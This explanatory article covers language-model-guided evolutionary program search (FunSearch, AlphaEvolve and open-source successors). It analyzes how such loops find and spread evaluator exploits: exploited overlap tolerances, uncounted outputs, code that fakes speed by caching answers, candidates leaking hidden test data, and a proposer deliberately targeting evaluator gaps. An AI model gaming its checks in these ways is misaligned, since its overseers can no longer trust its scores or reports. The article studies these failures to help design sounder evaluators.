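# Language-model-guided evolutionary search over programs and prompts, and the exploits it finds

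## How a language model and a selection loop search together

Language-model-guided evolutionary search is a method for improving computer programs automatically. A language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) writes a program, and other software runs and scores it. A control loop stores the result and adds the better programs to the model's next prompt as material for another attempt. The loop may repeat a few hundred times or a million. The method developed from genetic programming, which mutates and recombines code with no knowledge of what the code computes; here a language model makes the changes. The best-known examples are FunSearch (December 2023) and AlphaEvolve (May 2025), both from Google DeepMind. Researchers have used such systems on open problems in mathematics, and companies have used them on chip circuits, demand forecasts and warehouse routes. Prompt optimizers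 use a similar loop to improve the instructions a model receives instead of code.

The language model is the *proposer*. It submits programs, called *candidates*, to the *evaluator*, the software that runs each program and returns its score. An *archive* stores the candidates and their scores. The loop selects earlier candidates from the archive, called *parents*, and shows them to the proposer to improve.

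The search combines two kinds of optimization, selection and planning. *Selection* is keeping candidates based on the scores they received, which the loop does without understanding why a candidate scored well. *Planning* is predicting what a candidate would do, before any scoring, and using that prediction to choose what to propose. Suppose the parent is a program that fits a curve to data. The language model is planning if it reads the code, infers that the step size is too large and writes a version with half the step. The loop is selecting when it keeps that version because it scored 0.87 against the parent's 0.86, and it would have kept the version even if the model had halved the step for a bad reason.

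An *exploit* is a candidate that gets a high score without doing what the evaluator's author wanted. The trade publication InfoQ (2026) gives the standard example of code that runs fast but is subtly wrong in ways the tests do not catch. A candidate counts as an exploit whether the proposer deliberately targeted a gap in the tests or hit it by chance with an ordinary edit. The difference matters mostly for the remedy, because an instruction not to cheat might prevent deliberate exploits but can't prevent accidental ones.

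### The loop, step by step

A person begins by writing an evaluator and a starting program. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluator as a function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers, where higher is always better. For mathematical problems, this function is typically very simple. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as one-line functions that return constants. Comments in the file mark the blocks that the proposer may change, and everything else stays fixed.

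The loop then picks a parent program from the archive, adds a few other stored programs as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. The white paper's sample prompt, for an image classifier, contains an earlier program that reached 79.6% accuracy, the current one at 86.2%, and a request for a new idea drawn from expert knowledge of machine learning. The sample reply opens with a diagnosis that the network has only three blocks and would do better with more capacity and some regularization. It then lists the edits, which double the number of blocks and swap the optimizer. The reply thus includes both a plan and a prediction about accuracy on unseen data before anyone has trained the new network. The stated reason may not have produced the edit, however, since language models can supply a reason for almost anything.

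Software applies the edits to the parent, the evaluator runs the resulting child, and the child goes into the archive with its scores. Then the loop picks another parent and starts over.

Improvements accumulate over repeated mutation and selection. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. The program that found the procedure began as a standard gradient-based optimizer. Novikov and colleagues count fifteen mutations between it and the final version, which has injected noise, a clipping threshold that rises and falls in cycles, and a penalty that pulls the numbers it optimizes toward whole and half values. Selection acts on whole programs, so some of these additions may do nothing and have survived only because they were in the same program as useful ones.

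### One pass on 26 circles

A packing problem from the results of Novikov and colleagues illustrates the loop. The task is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, inside a square of side 1 without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a program that outputs 26 centres and 26 radii.

Under the problem statement, a sound evaluator must check that there are 26 circles, that each lies inside the square, and that no two overlap. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r lies inside the square if x and y are both between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii, and the evaluator must test this for all 325 pairs. If every check passes, the score is the sum of all the radii. Otherwise, the candidate scores zero.

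Suppose the starting program lays out a 6 × 6 grid of circles with radius 1/12 and fills 26 of the 36 places. Its score, the sum of the radii, is 26/12, or about 2.167. The loop sends the program and its score to the proposer, which replaces the partly empty grid with a full 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 and adds one small circle in the gap between four neighbours. The gap has room for a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, so the new score is about 2.541. The evaluator runs the new program, all the checks pass, and the program enters the archive as a likely parent. Another proposal might add a 26th circle of radius 0.1 to the same grid for a score of 2.6, but the evaluator would reject it because that circle would overlap its neighbours.

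Later candidates would replace the grid with a numerical optimizer that sets all 78 numbers. Novikov and colleagues report raising the best known total from 2.6340 to 2.6358. That gain of 0.0018 is much smaller than the 0.37 that one decent idea added in the made-up pass above.

When margins are that thin, the evaluator's details matter a lot. Computers store numbers with rounding error, so evaluators usually allow a small tolerance. If the author lets circles overlap, or stick out of the square, by 0.001, every radius can grow by 0.0005, which adds 0.013 to the total, about seven times the margin of the record. If the author forgets to count the circles, a program that returns a 10 × 10 grid of a hundred circles scores 5.0. Both candidates are exploits. The hundred circles would probably come only from a proposer that planned it or from a bug, but a numerical optimizer that enlarges the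 radii will use up the tolerance even if the proposer never considered it, and selection will keep the result.

### Islands, archives, edits and mixed models

A loop that always chose the best program as the parent would soon fill its archive with near-copies of it. Designers usually guard against this in two ways.

A search can split its archive into *islands*, subpopulations that develop separately. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, draws parents from one island at a time and favours short programs that score well. At intervals it deletes the programs on the worse half of the islands, judged by each island's best program, and restarts each of those islands from a copy of a top program on a surviving island.

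The other defence is a grid called MAP-Elites. Each axis is a trait of the program, and each cell holds only the best program so far with that combination of traits. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as example traits. A long program with a middling score keeps its place as long as no other program in its cell beats it. AlphaEvolve combines the grid with islands. Both soften selection, since a new program has to beat only others in its cell or island to stay available as a parent. This helps preserve unusual ideas, but it equally helps preserve an unusual exploit, which can stay in its own cell while its score is still mediocre and improve from there.

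For large files, AlphaEvolve has the proposer return a list of edits, each pairing an exact passage from the parent program with its replacement. For short programs, or when a small change isn't enough, it can have the proposer rewrite the whole block. An edited child keeps nearly all of its parent's code, including any flaws in the scoring logic. A rewrite can remove inherited flaws, but it can also break code that worked.

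Most systems also draw on more than one model. AlphaEvolve launched with two versions of Google's Gemini, using the fast, cheap Flash for breadth and the stronger Pro for depth (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that runs with only top-end models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally called a cheap one. They guess that the weaker model helps because its ideas are different, though worse on average, but their comparison doesn't separate this explanation from others.

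AlphaEvolve users can order tests from easiest to hardest, so that weak candidates fail early and use little compute. They can also have a second language model grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the scores. However, such a grade is easier for the search to exploit than a geometric check.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch on 14 December 2023, the day the paper appeared in *Nature*. The main demonstration was on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with coordinates 0, 1 and 2, such that no three points lie on a line. Nobody knows the answer beyond six dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a program skeleton that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that keeps the set valid. The language model wrote only the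 function that assigns the priorities. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 points, compared with the previous best of 496.

The skeleton also protects against exploits. It rejects any illegal point, so every set it builds is a valid cap set, however poor the priority function. An evolved function could get a false score only by tampering with the software that runs it.

AlphaEvolve gives up much of that protection to search a wider range of programs. FunSearch evolves one Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needs an evaluation that finishes within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and its evaluations can run for hours on specialized hardware. It also needs fewer model samples. FunSearch's results took on the order of a million, while Novikov and colleagues say that thousands are enough for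 AlphaEvolve.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also differ in how much the quality of the model matters. For FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one, reported that the results were not very sensitive to the choice, and said they believed the model made little use of context about the problem. They regarded it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better as the underlying model improves. AlphaEvolve relies more on planning than FunSearch, which relied on selection.

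The drop from millions to thousands isn't a reliable measure of how much planning helps, because models, prompts, code length and evaluators all changed between the two systems, and the comparison comes from the developers. Georgiev and colleagues provide something closer to a controlled test. On one problem about integrals of functions (an autocorrelation inequality), they ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one whose output cost about thirty times as much per token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but at those prices it was still much better value, and many cheap runs beat the bound in the literature for a few dollars. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

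On the same problem, adding a sentence to the prompt greatly improved the result. A Nikodym set is a kind of point set in a finite grid of q² points, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment and added to the prompt that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when q is large. The new run immediately came within a constant factor of that number and later matched it. Because the change was to the proposer's prompt, the gain has to come from the planning side. The researchers present the experiment as a sign of how important expert guidance can be, though they give no count of repeated runs. Others doubt how much the loop adds at all over *independent sampling*, which means drawing many candidates from the task description alone and keeping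 the best.

When Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve on their own infrastructure, they often added back FunSearch's kind of protection by hand. For data-centre scheduling, the evolved function only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has already found capable of running the job, so a bad function can waste capacity but can't assign a job to a machine that can't run it. Novikov and colleagues say the deployed version recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. For a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini, the evolved code decides how to divide the computation into tiles but doesn't change the arithmetic; the average speedup was 23%. In one project without this protection, the proposer rewrote low-level compiler output for the attention computation, a core part of most language models. The team checked every candidate against the original code on random inputs,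 but evidently didn't consider those tests sufficient for deployment, and had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs.

### Search mode: programs that search

The plain loop is inefficient for many mathematical problems because calling a language model takes far longer and costs far more than checking a candidate solution. Checking one arrangement of circles, for example, takes a tiny fraction of a second, and a conventional optimizer can test millions of arrangements in the time the model needs to write a few programs.

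Georgiev and colleagues get round this with *search mode*, in which each candidate is a search procedure rather than a program that constructs the object directly. The procedure has a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to the model thus sets off a huge number of fast computations. Each procedure starts from the best construction found so far and earns its score by improving on it. This favours broad, exploratory procedures early in a run and, later, ones that make fine adjustments to an already good construction.

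Optimization happens at three levels. In the circle problem, the evolved program moves 26 circles around and keeps the arrangements with larger sums of radii. One level up, the loop keeps the programs whose searches ended with the highest scores. At the top level, the proposer uses those programs to predict what sort of search would do better. The evolved program tests millions of arrangements against the evaluator's formula without a language model reading any of them, so the lowest level looks like the natural place for a numerical exploit such as the overlap slack to turn up. Georgiev and colleagues report loopholes of this general type, for instance where an evaluator checked a condition only at sample points instead of everywhere.

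In search mode, the final construction often comes from a chain of different procedures, each starting from the previous one's result, so rerunning the last program from scratch may not reproduce the record. The construction can still be fully checked, which is usually what matters to a mathematician.

When the same team wanted an idea that people could read, they switched to *generalizer mode*, in which one program has to solve the problem for every size n and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but it produced some of the results they found most exciting. It worked better when they showed the proposer good solutions for small n only.

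### Results, and where things stood in 2026

The 2025 white paper covered more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The follow-up by Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, covered 67 problems. They report that the system rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases, improved on them in several, and fell short of them in others. The list includes some solved problems, where matching the known solution was the best possible result.

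"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" acknowledges that experts using traditional methods could likely have matched some of AlphaEvolve's individual improvements. It emphasizes the scale of the work, with a typical problem taking at most a few hours to set up. In the paper's experiments, AlphaEvolve excelled at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that no one had spent the effort to find. According to the paper, it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

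Google opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025 and announced its general availability as a commercial product on 9 July 2026, in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). The page lists many customer results. The payments company Klarna says it explored nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and doubled the throughput of a training pipeline. The retailer Coolblue says 200 iterations cut its forecasting error by over 5%. These are testimonials published by the vendor, and the page includes no outside audit of them.

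According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service supplies the models, the program database and the software that builds prompts, but the customer has to write the evaluator, which determines whether an exploit scores well. Getting the evaluator right can take far longer than the few hours of setup suggest. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes subject experts who spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the search led to valid solutions.

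Open-source systems soon followed AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve reimplements its approach, with a MAP-Elites archive, several islands that occasionally exchange programs, and prompts that contain a parent and some inspirations. ShinkaEvolve changes the outer loop by refining the choice of parents, rejecting candidates that are too similar to earlier ones, and adapting its choice of model during the run. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a third system and reports that, in its developers' own tests, it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems at equal budgets, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9. Access to these systems matters more than their rankings for studying exploits, because anyone who runs an open system has the complete archive and can recheck every candidate.

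By default, the proposer in all of these systems writes each candidate in a single reply and receives feedback on it only from the evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. It assigns each island to one agent, a language model that can use tools and keeps a single conversation going for the whole search. Between formal scorings, the agent can write and run its own scripts, up to ten per submission in the main experiments, to generate test cases, measure how the current program behaves, or fit a constant. The agent also decides when to submit. It cannot see the formal test cases for the two heuristic-design tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop.

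To see what the experiments contribute, Peng and colleagues compared the full version with an otherwise identical one that could not run experiments. They did five *seed runs* (complete searches, each with new random choices) per method with each of three models. On both tasks, the full version had the best average final quality with every model, on both hidden and fresh cases, and it reached OpenEvolve's level with a fraction of the formal evaluations.

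An agent like this plans, but it may also do some small-scale selection inside the proposer. It decides what to submit before the evaluator has scored it, but it may already have tried several versions on its own tests and discarded the worse ones. It also has more ways to learn about the evaluator. Peng and colleagues withhold all printed output and full error messages from formal runs, because a candidate could otherwise use them to pass information about the hidden test data back to the agent. They rely on access rules for the rest, without an operating-system sandbox, and list that as a limitation.

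## What theory says selection and planning each contribute

The agents in *AgenticEvolve* can try several versions privately before they submit one, which makes it hard to say where planning stops and selection starts. The same difficulty arises in optimization more generally. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), an essay often cited in later writing on AI alignment, divides optimizers into two clusters. A selection process can try any option it likes and gets direct feedback on each, and only its final output matters. The essay's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a solution and scores the results. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten routes and keep the best, so every correction on the way matters.

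The outer loop of an evolutionary search is plainly selection in this sense, but the language model is harder to classify. Demski gives the similar example of a chess program, which is a controller because it has to play each move of a real game well, but which chooses its moves by searching through many imagined ones. He counts that inner search as selection. By the same reasoning, a language model that thinks of four possible edits, predicts how each would score and writes down the best is also selecting. Demski's distinction therefore doesn't separate the loop from the model. They differ in that the loop receives its scores, while the model predicts them. Demski notes that a search inside a model of the world can do only as well as that model allows. In the discussion beneath *Selection vs Control*, a commenter adds that if the model of the world is wrong, such a search may not optimize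 anything outside itself.

Demski's idea of control does fit one part of the proposer's job, choosing what to evaluate next, because each evaluation uses time and compute that can't be recovered. He treats this as a matter of degree. When evaluation takes no resources, brute force is enough, and the more it takes, the more depends on choosing well beforehand. AlphaEvolve is closer to the control end of this range than FunSearch was because its evaluations take longer.

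The contrast between selective and predictive optimisation more closely matches the division between loop and model. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates behaviour that follows from predictions about how to reach an outcome from behaviour that survives because it reached the outcome. A hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work, while bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection. The essay warns that people who mistake selected things for planned ones will assume too much intent, expect the behaviour to carry over to new situations, and underestimate how much searching produced it. The same warning applies to anyone who looks for a motive in an evolved program that games its tests.

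The essay also lists mixed cases, such as dog breeding, and its readers argued over whether prediction is just selection done in the head. One answer was that a predictive optimizer needs beliefs about the outside world, whatever else it has inside. Another reader, in the LessWrong comments, borrowed the writer Gwern's picture of a fast optimizer that is prone to hallucination working under a slow one that is grounded in results. This describes a proposer and an evaluator well, as long as the evaluator measures what its author thinks it measures. Both essays offer concepts and examples, but neither reports an experiment.

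### The odds of finding an exploit

Suppose each candidate independently has probability p of containing a particular exploit. The probability that all N candidates lack it is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 1,000, the search finds the exploit 63% of the time with 1,000 candidates and 99.97% of the time with 8,000. A long search is therefore almost certain to find an exploit that a handful of human submissions would almost never contain.

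Now suppose the exploit needs three changes, each useless without the other two. A program that fakes its speed, for example, might have to store the answer during a warm-up run, recognize the timed run, and return the stored answer. A blind mutation operator that makes each change with probability 1 in 1,000 makes all three in the same edit once in a billion tries, so its chance of success in 8,000 tries is about 1 in 125,000. A language model can plan the three changes together and propose them in one reply. If it does this once in 1,000 replies, its chance of success in 8,000 replies is again 99.97%. The whole difference comes from planning, because the calculation includes no selection.

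The probabilities are invented, but Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) observed the same pattern in legitimate bug fixes in *Evolution through Large Models*. They planted up to five bugs in a short function that computes the parity of four bits, and gave each mutation operator one edit to fix them all. Ordinary genetic-programming mutation succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs rose, and never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. A small language model with 300 million parameters, trained on code changes from GitHub, did fix all five. Its performance dropped only at the fifth bug, which was of a different type from the other four. However, misnamed variables are a familiar mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a model would come up with an exploit specific to one evaluator.

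Planning loses most of its advantage when each change raises the score by itself. If the loop keeps every such change and builds on it, a blind operator no longer has to make all three at once. It then needs about 1,830 edits on average, compared with 1,000 for the model that has the complete idea, and it finishes within 8,000 edits 99.9% of the time. The overlap tolerance in the circle-packing problem is an exploit of this kind, since every tiny increase in a radius adds to the score. Whether selection or planning finds an exploit therefore depends a good deal on how the score responds to partial changes. Even a change that neither helps nor hurts can survive in the archive by luck, or in its own MAP-Elites cell, until the others arrive, so one in a billion is the worst case for blind search.

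The formula also assumes independent draws with a constant p, which doesn't hold in a running loop. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026), a paper on finding equations that fit data, defends independence only within one batch, where every candidate comes from the same parent and prompt. This matters for forecasts based on p. Suppose that in half of seed runs the early parents lead the model toward an exploit with p = 1 in 500, and in the other half the model never generates it. The average p is still 1 in 1,000, but only half of the runs will ever find the exploit, however long they last.

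A language model may also propose the same ideas repeatedly. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result without scoring it. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation came from swapping details such as left for right. Ordinary random mutation showed no comparable convergence. The programs were written in a toy language for steering an agent around a grid, and the chains had no archive or inspiration programs to push them toward other structures, so the percentages probably don't carry over to AlphaEvolve. The tendency is still a reason to doubt that 8,000 replies are all independent tries.

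*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) suggests measuring the language model's contribution by how much more probability it places on improvements than a random perturbation would. The paper attributes both the model's strengths and its weaknesses to its learned expectations about what good solutions look like. These expectations make the early search efficient but later pull it toward conventional answers.

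### How an exploit spreads

Planning can put an exploit into the archive once. What happens to it afterwards depends mainly on selection.

Take an archive of 200 candidates, one of which contains an exploit. Suppose the loop is three times as likely to choose that candidate as any other whenever it needs a parent, every child of an exploiting parent copies the exploit, and 200 children replace the whole archive in each round. If x is the exploit's share of the archive, the expected share in the next round is

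3x / (1 + 2x)

This is the same as tripling the odds each round. The odds start at 1 to 199, and the share rises to 1.5%, 4.3%, 12% and 29% over the first four rounds. After the fifth round the odds are 243 to 199, a share of 55%, and after the seventh the share is 92%. For most of the takeover, someone who looked at a few random candidates would probably have seen nothing wrong.

These figures are averages. In the first round, the single carrier has about a 5% chance of leaving no children. The spread also depends on how often children inherit the exploit. If one child in five loses it, the exploit's share after five rounds is 25%, and it levels off at 70%. If more than two children in three lose it, the exploit dies out despite its threefold advantage. Exploits should therefore spread faster through edits, which keep more of the parent, than through rewrites. Real archives also keep old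 candidates and divide them among islands, which slows the spread. The size of this effect can only be measured from records of actual runs.

This calculation doesn't include intent, so an exploit the model worked out in detail spreads at the same rate as one that came from a typo, if both score the same and survive copying equally well.

### A limit on independent sampling that loops escape

Independent sampling has a known limit on how far it can move away from what the model would write anyway. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, one takes the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and then averages over the outputs that selection produces. If a system draws N candidates from one fixed distribution and keeps the best,

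KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The right-hand side is 7.99 for 8,000 draws and 12.8 for a million, so even 125 times as many draws add little distance.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which researchers had long used as the exact value, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a higher score for 1. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however many draws one takes, because selection can at most double the probability of 1, which starts at one half. The expression is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that N draws rarely repeat one, which is plausible for long programs.

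The same setup gives a limit that is easier to apply to exploits. Keeping the best of N draws multiplies the probability of any particular output by at most N. If the model would write an exploit once in a billion replies, the exploit's chance of being selected from 8,000 draws is at most 1 in 125,000.

Both limits stop applying once a loop uses its first winner as a parent, because the proof requires the model to sample from a fixed distribution. *EvoX* (2026) formally describes a loop in which a search strategy builds each new model input from the current database of scored candidates, so the distribution changes during the run. The example of three changes that each raise the score separately shows how large the effect can be. A single blind edit of the starting program contains the complete exploit once in a billion tries, while 8,000 edits with selection produce it 99.9% of the time.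 The KL divergence between those two outcomes is at least 20.7, compared with the 7.99 that 8,000 independent draws could reach. Independent sampling would need about 2.6 billion draws for the bound to allow a divergence of 20.7.

One can fix the bound by adding up the contributions from each round. If a loop runs for 100 rounds and keeps only the best of 80 children as the next parent each time, each round contributes at most 3.39 relative to a loop that picks the next parent at random. The total for the same 8,000 calls is then at most about 339. This ceiling is correct but far too high to rule out any exploit worth worrying about.

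*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a similar contrast between best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to raise a score. It describes best-of-N as searching "very locally around the initial policy", with a KL divergence that grows like the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. An evolutionary loop also builds on its last result, though it doesn't change the weights. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize, so a divergence of 20.7 shows that the bound fails for loops but is little evidence of how much more strongly they optimize.

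How much a loop gains from its parents depends on whether mutations preserve the parents' quality. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, prove this in a simple model where each candidate is a number and its score is that number. Fresh candidates come from a standard normal distribution. A mutation multiplies the parent by a factor μ and adds random noise.

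- If μ is below 1, each edit loses part of the parent's advantage. The best score after n calls then grows like √(2 ln n), which is the rate for independent draws up to a constant factor. That quantity rises only from 4.2 at 8,000 calls to 5.3 at a million.
- If μ equals 1, edits preserve the parent's value on average and the best score grows in proportion to n.
- If μ is above 1, edits improve on good parents by more than they improve on poor ones, and growth is exponential.

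The proportional growth at μ = 1 requires no foresight, only blind edits and a loop that keeps the better version. Planning would show up as a factor above 1. Scores in this model have no ceiling, whereas a packing problem has a best possible answer, so exponential growth could last only for a while in practice. The model suggests that people who doubt the loop would be right if the pull toward familiar code that Gurkan and colleagues observed also pulls scores back toward the average. In that case, μ is below 1 and the loop adds little to independent sampling. They measured structure, not scores, so their data can't show whether scores follow the same pattern.

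Brandenberger and colleagues also prove that a search can need a large archive. In their test problem, the search must recover a hidden string of n bits from parity equations, and it needs on the order of w + 2^(n − w) queries if it can store w candidates. Ignoring constant factors, a 30-bit string takes a few dozen queries with an archive of 30 and about a million with an archive of 10. An archive that has filled up with one exploit's descendants may hold 200 programs and still work like a small one. The exploit would then reduce the search's ability to find honest solutions, as well as displacing the ones it had.

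### Why the top score favours evaluator error

A candidate's score is its true quality plus the evaluator's error. Choosing the highest score therefore favours both good candidates and those the evaluator overrates. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues work through the simplest version, regressional Goodhart. If true quality X and evaluator error Z are independent and normally distributed, the share of a winner's lead that is real is, on average,

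Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.5, the share is 0.8, so a candidate that scores 4 points above average is really about 3.2 points better. Late in a run, the surviving candidates may differ far less. If the standard deviation of their true quality has fallen to 0.1 while the error is unchanged, only about 4% of the winner's lead is real. Under these assumptions, more selection still never makes the true result worse on average, but true quality improves less than the scores do.

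Exploits can make it worse, because they are rare errors of great size. Suppose honest candidates get accurate scores that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One candidate in a thousand is an exploit that scores 6 and has a true quality of 0. Keeping the best of N independent draws then gives these averages:

| Draws | Chance that an exploit wins | True quality of the winner |
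|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 8,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

True quality rises and then falls back to its starting level, while the winning score keeps rising. The candidates in this example have no intent and no parents.

Gao and colleagues measured a curve of that shape. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model (a neural network that scores answers) in place of the human and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the imitations. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, that score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 draws, then tested it at 60,000.

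They attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers into a range where the proxy no longer tracks quality. Their example is a reward model that learned to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. They also describe adversarial Goodhart, in which the system being optimized actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022 they thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warned that their formulas might break down once models became strong enough. A proposer that reads the evaluator's code and targets a gap in it would be an example of adversarial Goodhart.

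Later work ties the useful amount of optimization to the quality of the evaluator. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, with a reward model trained on M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly like the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. Once K exceeds ln M, more optimization can't increase the achievable gain and risks overoptimization. Best-of-N has a K of about ln N − 1, so the useful number of draws is of the same order as the number of comparisons, and smaller if few of the comparisons bear on the task. More data helps slowly, because doubling the achievable gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

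That result concerns evaluators that learned from examples, such as a second language model that grades programs for simplicity. A hand-written check of 26 circles has no training data, and it gives the same flawed program the same false score every time. Rescoring a candidate with the same evaluator can therefore reveal a lucky measurement on a noisy benchmark, but not an exploit of a fixed gap in the check.

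### Does a hybrid inherit the dangerous half of each?

These calculations suggest that a system combining a language model with a selection loop would find exploits that blind evolution would never reach, because planning can assemble parts that don't raise the score on their own. The system would also keep exploits that the model never meant to write, because selection retains whatever scores highly, regardless of how it was produced.

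*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports the point about reach. It establishes conditions under which pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective provably ends in catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. The paper is about capable AIs acting in complex environments, which is a long way from a program that packs circles, but a milder form of its logic applies to search. A gap in an evaluator does little harm until the search is competent enough to reach it.

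But a planner can propose only what the model can conceive, which is less than the argument implies. The repetitive chains in *Mutation Without Variation* suggest that the range of ideas can be small. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), which analyzes the paths that such searches take, describes strong models as effective local refiners that make progress close to solutions they already have. If that is typical, three-part inventions are rarer than the calculation with one idea in 1,000 assumes. Blind search can also find numerical oddities by chance that no model would propose. A hybrid can do this only when its candidates are themselves search programs, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode.

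Planning can also delay exploits, though it doesn't rule them out. A model that avoids cheating, because of its training or its instructions, has a lower probability p of producing the exploit on each draw. Suppose p falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A run of 8,000 draws then finds the exploit about 8% of the time instead of almost always. Across twenty such runs, the chance that at least one finds it is still about 80%, and selection will spread it in that run as it would any other high scorer.

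The proposer can also remove an exploit when the loop shows it an exploiting parent. If it repairs the flaw in more than two-thirds of the children, the exploit in the earlier example dies out despite its threefold advantage. A hybrid can therefore take the designer's intent into account even though its loop does not. But the proposer might instead refine the exploit, because the prompt presents the parent as a high-scoring program to improve, and a model could reasonably infer that the task rewards the trick.

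The argument correctly describes what can happen. A loop that ranks candidates by score ignores intent, and Lehman and colleagues observed the model's reach, at least for bug fixes. How often hybrids produce exploits depends on how likely the model is to propose one, how large an advantage the exploit's score gives it, and how faithfully its offspring copy it. The mathematics does not determine any of these quantities. A legitimate solution with a higher score would also cancel the exploit's advantage, and good planning produces more legitimate solutions.

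### Features that nobody scores

Evaluators measure only a few properties of a program. A score for speed and correct output may not reflect whether people can read the code, whether it handles inputs outside the test set, or whether it writes files where it shouldn't. If a feature has no effect on the score, selection doesn't favor or remove it, but it can still spread by being in programs that score well for other reasons. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and it could explain the additions to AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program that may do nothing. If one candidate in 200 has both a clever speed-up and a careless file write, and the same threefold advantage applies, both features will be in 55% of the archive after five rounds.

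Where these features come from depends on the proposer. Blind mutation adds them at random, and since most random changes to readable code make it less readable, good properties that nobody scores should gradually disappear. A language model adds some features out of habit, and these can be in nearly every candidate from the start, leaving no alternatives to select even if someone later adds those features to the score. Some of these habits are good, such as using clear names and checking inputs, so planning may preserve things that the evaluator's author wanted but forgot to measure. Gurkan and colleagues showed that models drift back to a few familiar structures when nothing is scored. The same plausibly happens to unscored features during a scored run, but their experiment didn't test this.

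Many features that nobody scores still affect the score indirectly. A check for invalid input takes a little time, so if the score measures speed, selection works against the check. Suppose one candidate in 200 lacks the check and is therefore 10% more likely to become a parent. With faithful copying, candidates without the check are a majority after about 56 rounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose work Gao and colleagues cite, showed that when a proxy omits some of the features that matter, optimization by any method can cause unlimited loss under certain conditions. A planner might remove the check much sooner, because anyone who reads the code with speed in mind can see that the check takes time, and deleting it takes a single edit.

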